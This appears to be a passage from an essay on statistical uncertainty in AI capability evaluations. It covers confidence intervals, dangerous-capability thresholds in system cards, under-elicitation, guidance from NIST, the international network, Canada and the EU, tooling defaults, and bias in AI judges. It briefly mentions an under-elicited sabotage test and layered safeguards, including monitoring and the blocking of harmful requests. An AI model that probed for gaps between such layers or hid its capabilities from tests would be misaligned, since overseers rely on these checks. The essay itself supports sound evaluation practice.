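Another defence is that thresholds leave a margin for error. On the DNA design test, Astra won 11.27% of its comparisons with a standard design program, far below OpenAI's 90% threshold. Even if all 50 tasks for any given protein always had the same result, leaving only 11 independent results, the upper end of the Wilson interval would be only about 40%, so sampling error would not change the decision.

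The margin is only meaningful if the threshold is set correctly. OpenAI based this threshold on a survey of 20 experts and its own specialists' judgement, and has since retired the test because its "correct" answers were another model's predictions. For three newer biology tests, it surveyed 14 experts and calls the thresholds preliminary. One of those tests covers only three coronaviruses. Astra's best score on it was 0.45, well below the threshold of 0.75, but three viruses are too few to show how much the score would vary with others.

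Margins matter most for models close to a safety threshold. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported in July that none of the three models it covered reached the High level for AI self-improvement. By November, OpenAI had placed GPT-6.2 Astra at that level but not GPT-6.2 Sol, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026). When a threshold separates two models released together, readers need to know how far each model was from it.

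Developers can also argue that sampling error is a smaller problem than under-elicitation, which is when a test fails to bring out what a model can do. Astra's TroubleshootingBench score supports this argument. Adjusting the score for questions the model refused to answer raises it from 48.44% to 63.46%, a change of 15 points, while the half-width of the Wilson interval is about 8 points. In the second part of the Opus 4.6 review, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic had less confidence in one sabotage test because the model was under-elicited.

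The protein-binding test may be a more extreme case. Each task offered five candidates, one of them correct, and Astra scored 0.0%. Naming one candidate at random would be right 20% of the time. Sol, generally the weaker model, scored 7.6%. Astra may have named several candidates or none, since the instructions didn't specify how many were correct. Either way, its score is poor evidence that it lacks the knowledge, and reporting a narrow interval around zero would only make the result look more convincing.

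Evaluators should still report the interval when a model may be under-elicited, because under-elicitation and sampling error can both make a dangerous model look safe, and one doesn't cancel the other. An evaluator making a rule-out claim should start from the upper limit of the interval and add the possible gain from stronger prompting or a version of the model without refusals. OpenAI partly does this for one protein test, where it ran two versions of Astra and reported the higher score.

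A threshold decision is only one layer of protection. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes several others, including isolated test environments, safeguards that block harmful requests, and monitoring. If two layers each miss 1% of attacks, together they miss 0.01% if their failures are independent, but 1% if the same attacks get past both. Developers can find the combined rate only by testing the layers together, and they should report how many attacks the test included.

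## What official guidance asks evaluators to report

NIST, Canada, the EU and an international network of government institutes have each published official guidance on reporting test results. The four documents differ in audience, legal force and how much reporting they call for.

### Audience and legal force

In January 2026 NIST released AI 800-2, a draft on automated tests of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the practices as voluntary and mainly for technical staff at organizations that develop, deploy or evaluate AI. NIST took comments until 31 March, and in September Arawjo still cited the document as a working draft.

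*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed in July. The Network's members are the EU and nine countries, including the US and the UK. According to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), *Best Practice* builds on NIST's draft and is for outside evaluators who run existing tests. Several members published companion posts. One of these, the Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, makes proposals to everyone who publishes evaluations, including developers.

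Only the EU's guidance is backed by a binding law. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is also voluntary, but developers can follow it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also show this in other ways. The Commission could begin enforcing the rules in August 2026. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the Code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test their most advanced models.

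According to the Network's summary, Appendix 3 of that chapter requires evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test is internally valid if its result is sound under the test's own conditions, and externally valid if the result carries over to the real world. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices that may promote all three.

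To judge reproducibility, readers need to know how much results vary by chance. If a developer reports 16 passes out of 20 and another team gets 12 out of 20 on new questions of the same kind, Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.30, so the lower score doesn't contradict the developer's.

| Document | Audience | Legal force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | Developers, deployers, outside evaluators | Voluntary | Uncertainty estimates and qualified claims |
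| Network's best practice | Outside evaluators | Voluntary | Power analysis where possible; standard errors or intervals |
| Canadian post | All evaluators | Proposals only | Confidence intervals for almost all evaluations |
| EU Code, Appendix 3 | Developers of the most advanced models | Voluntary way to comply with a binding law | Internal validity, external validity, reproducibility |

### Sample size

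The Network asks evaluators to choose the number of items by power analysis where possible, and to make several attempts at each. It sets no minimum and has no rule for benchmarks that are smaller than the power analysis requires.

Evaluators often adjust prompts and settings to get the best performance from a model. The Network also recommends doing this on one part of the benchmark and reporting the score on another, which leaves even fewer items for scoring when the benchmark is small. As a starting point, it suggests using 70 to 80% of the items for tuning and 20 to 30% for the final score.

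| Items in the benchmark | Items left for the score | 95% half-width at a 50% score | Half-width with all items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 6 to 9 | 33 to 40 points | 18 points |
| 100 | 20 to 30 | 18 to 22 | 10 |
| 500 | 100 to 150 | 8 to 10 | 4 |
| 1,000 | 200 to 300 | 6 to 7 | 3 |

Keeping the two parts separate is sound advice. In the earlier example of 40 equally good combinations of model and prompt, choosing the best one and scoring it on the same 30 items overstated its accuracy by 17 points. But the suggested proportions suit only large benchmarks. The Network calls them a rule of thumb and adds that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more.

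With 100 items, an evaluator could tune the prompt on 50 and score the other 50, then swap the halves and repeat. Every item then counts towards the score, and no item is scored with a prompt that was tuned on it. But the two rounds may produce different prompts, so the score describes the tuning method rather than any single prompt.

The Network excludes tests of AI agents from the document's scope, although it notes that many of the same practices apply. Some of the smallest sets, such as AISI's simulated attacks and METR's longest tasks, test agents. AISI says the Network's next guidance will pay particular attention to agent tests.

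France's institute INESIA recommends that evaluators with little money start with a light test to check for signs of a problem. A 20-item test is reasonable for this if it turns up a failure, but if it turns up none, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14%.

### Which uncertainty to report

According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft distinguishes two sources of variation, the choice of items and the randomness of each attempt, as Miller's formula does. NIST also warns that the analysis may leave out the effects of prompt format and the test environment, so a careful report would name the sources of variation that its interval includes.

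The Princeton researchers want NIST to treat reliability as a separate result. They tested 14 models with five runs per task and found that reliability had improved only marginally while accuracy rose steadily. Five runs per task can show how consistent a model is across a benchmark, but they are weak evidence about any single task. A model with a 55% chance of success on a task will pass it five times in a row about 5% of the time.

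The Network accepts standard errors, confidence intervals or Bayesian credible intervals. An evaluator could follow its advice and still mislead readers, because the usual standard error for 20 passes out of 20 is zero. Arawjo complains that such guidance tells people to calculate intervals but not which method works on small sets.

The Canadian AI Safety Institute doesn't name a method either, but it gives a good example. For 83 correct answers out of 100, it reports a 95% interval of 74 to 89%, which matches the Wilson interval. The normal approximation would give 76 to 90%.

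The post explains the interval less accurately, describing it as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions. That range would have to be wider than a confidence interval, because a new score has its own sampling error. A second set of 100 questions would give a score inside the first interval only about five times in six.

### What evaluators may claim

The Network's document doesn't cover how to interpret results, but it asks evaluators to define in advance what they are measuring, which limits what they can claim later. NIST's draft includes a practice on qualifying claims. The Princeton researchers would add a warning that a single run doesn't establish that a model is reliable.

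The Canadian AI Safety Institute gives the most specific advice on claims. It asks evaluators to state the purpose of a test, the uses it applies to, its known limits and any conflicts of interest. It also explains how to compare two models. If one scores 83 out of 100 and the other 87, their intervals overlap, so there may be no statistical reason to think either is better.

The caution is right in this example. If both models answered the same 100 questions once, a 4-point gap can't be significant under the exact McNemar test, however the answers are distributed. But requiring that the intervals not overlap is too strict as a general test, as is the similar rule that Hariri and colleagues use. Suppose one model scores 83, and the other scores 90 by getting the same 83 questions right plus seven more. Their intervals, 74 to 89% and 83 to 94%, overlap, yet the McNemar test gives a p-value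 of 0.016. Evaluators should instead report an interval for the difference between the scores.

The Canadian institute also advises evaluators to withhold some material, such as questions about weapons or methods for getting around safeguards. They can usually still publish the number of items, attempts and passes, which would let readers calculate an interval even when the questions must stay secret.

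### What the 16% figure counted

Arawjo writes that only 16% of over 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. The figure comes from *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), in which 29 experts reviewed 445 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Each paper introduced a benchmark for language models or substantially changed an existing one.

For each paper, one reviewer noted the statistical methods used to combine and compare results, and a second reviewer sorted these notes into categories. Of the 445 papers, 71 (16.0%) "used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare the results". A plain average doesn't qualify. Bean and colleagues also describe the 16% as papers with "any statistical testing", which is too narrow because error bars without a test qualify.

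The 16% figure doesn't show how many papers used suitable statistics. Bean and colleagues cite GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, as an example of good practice because its creators reported standard deviations over several runs. Those standard deviations capture chance variation between runs, but not from the choice of problems. Probably fewer than 16% of papers, then, report an interval that fits their claims.

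Reviewers also disagreed with each other fairly often. Two reviewers read each of 46 papers, and their average agreement over 30 questions was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a yes/no question, that means agreeing about 76% of the time. They may have agreed more often about statistics, which takes less judgement than many of the other topics.

The review excludes system cards and any benchmarks that companies released without peer review. It also ends in 2024, so it can't show whether the newer guidance has changed anything. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, a post for a 2026 machine-learning conference, still describes the use of such methods as uneven.

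Bean and colleagues ask benchmark creators to report the sample size, justify its statistical power and give uncertainty estimates for all main scores. They accept that confidence intervals may sometimes require too much computation. That can be true when the intervals rely on repeated runs, but a Wilson interval for a single run needs only the number of passes and the number of items.

### What evaluation tools print

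Software defaults may explain part of the gap between guidance and practice. Arawjo looked at tools for running small evaluations and found that almost none report uncertainty. Two industry products, promptfoo and Weights & Biases' Weave, had no feature for reporting it. LLM Comparator, a research tool, displays 95% intervals with no explanation of how they are calculated. Arawjo's own earlier tool, ChainForge, draws bar charts without error bars, which Arawjo now says encourages overconfident decisions.

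The evalstats package prints intervals automatically, but only if the user exports the results and runs a separate analysis. If the testing software reported intervals by default, they would reach people who never think to run that analysis. The default would have to use a method that works on small sets, such as the Wilson interval.

### Intervals on faulty tests

The argument for generally requiring evaluators to report intervals is that readers may trust a bare score too much. The Canadian AI Safety Institute warns that without clear reporting, results "cannot be trusted, compared, or used to make real decisions". Arawjo considers having no uncertainty estimate far riskier than choosing an imperfect method.

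The main objection to reporting an interval is that it can make a bad test look precise. The usual formulas assume that the items are a random sample, but only 7.0% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed relied on random sampling alone. They give the example of AIME, which uses numbers that people can handle without a calculator. A model could have a narrow interval around its AIME score and still struggle with larger numbers.

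AI judges provide the clearest evidence for this objection. Many researchers have a language model grade the answers, check that it mostly agrees with human graders, and then run ordinary statistics on its grades. Arawjo found that this produces too many false positives. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, the risk was highest when agreement was "almost perfect". This is probably because a consistent judge adds little random noise, so even a slight bias towards one system becomes statistically significant.

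Suppose an AI judge passes 800 of 1,000 answers. The normal interval is 77.5 to 82.5%. People then grade 50 other answers, of which the judge passed 42. They reject five of those 42 and agree with the judge on the other 45 answers. The judge's pass rate is too high by about 5/50, or 10 percentage points.

A method called prediction-powered inference, which the Network also mentions, uses the human grades to correct the score. If $f$ is the judge's grade and $y$ the human one, with $N$ answers graded by the judge alone and $n$ graded by both, then:

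$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(y_j-f_j), \qquad SE = \sqrt{\frac{\text{Var}(f)}{N}+\frac{\text{Var}(y-f)}{n}}$$

The corrected pass rate is 70%, with an interval of 61% to 79%. The original interval was less than a third as wide and did not contain 70%. Most of the extra width comes from having only 50 human grades.

Even for a test with ten items, readers need an interval as well as the counts, because most of them don't know the Wilson formula for computing one. A related objection is that below some size, evaluators should give only counts, much like the 15-item cutoff in evalstats. Counts can't suggest false precision, and readers who know the formula can compute the interval themselves.

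Both sides can be right, because sampling error and bias are separate problems. An evaluator should always publish the counts, add an interval suited to them, and say which sources of random variation the interval covers. Known faults need a separate estimate, though sometimes a simple bound is enough.

For example, suppose a model passes 300 of 500 items, but up to 100 of the items may have leaked into its training data. If the leak made no difference, the interval is 56 to 64%. If the model passed all 100 only because of the leak, it passed 200 of the other 400, which gives an interval of 45 to 55%. The evaluator can report 45 to 64% and explain that most of this range comes from the possible leak.

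Sometimes no one can bound the bias, for instance when the whole test may have leaked. The evaluator can still report the counts and an interval for repeat runs on the same items, but should make no claim about performance on new items. If the rules required only an interval, a developer could publish a narrow one for such a test and appear to have met the standard.

It is also unclear how much any requirement to report uncertainty would change decisions. Arawjo cites studies in which charts of uncertainty helped people make better decisions, but hasn't tested whether evalstats users would still ignore the intervals and pick the highest-scoring model.
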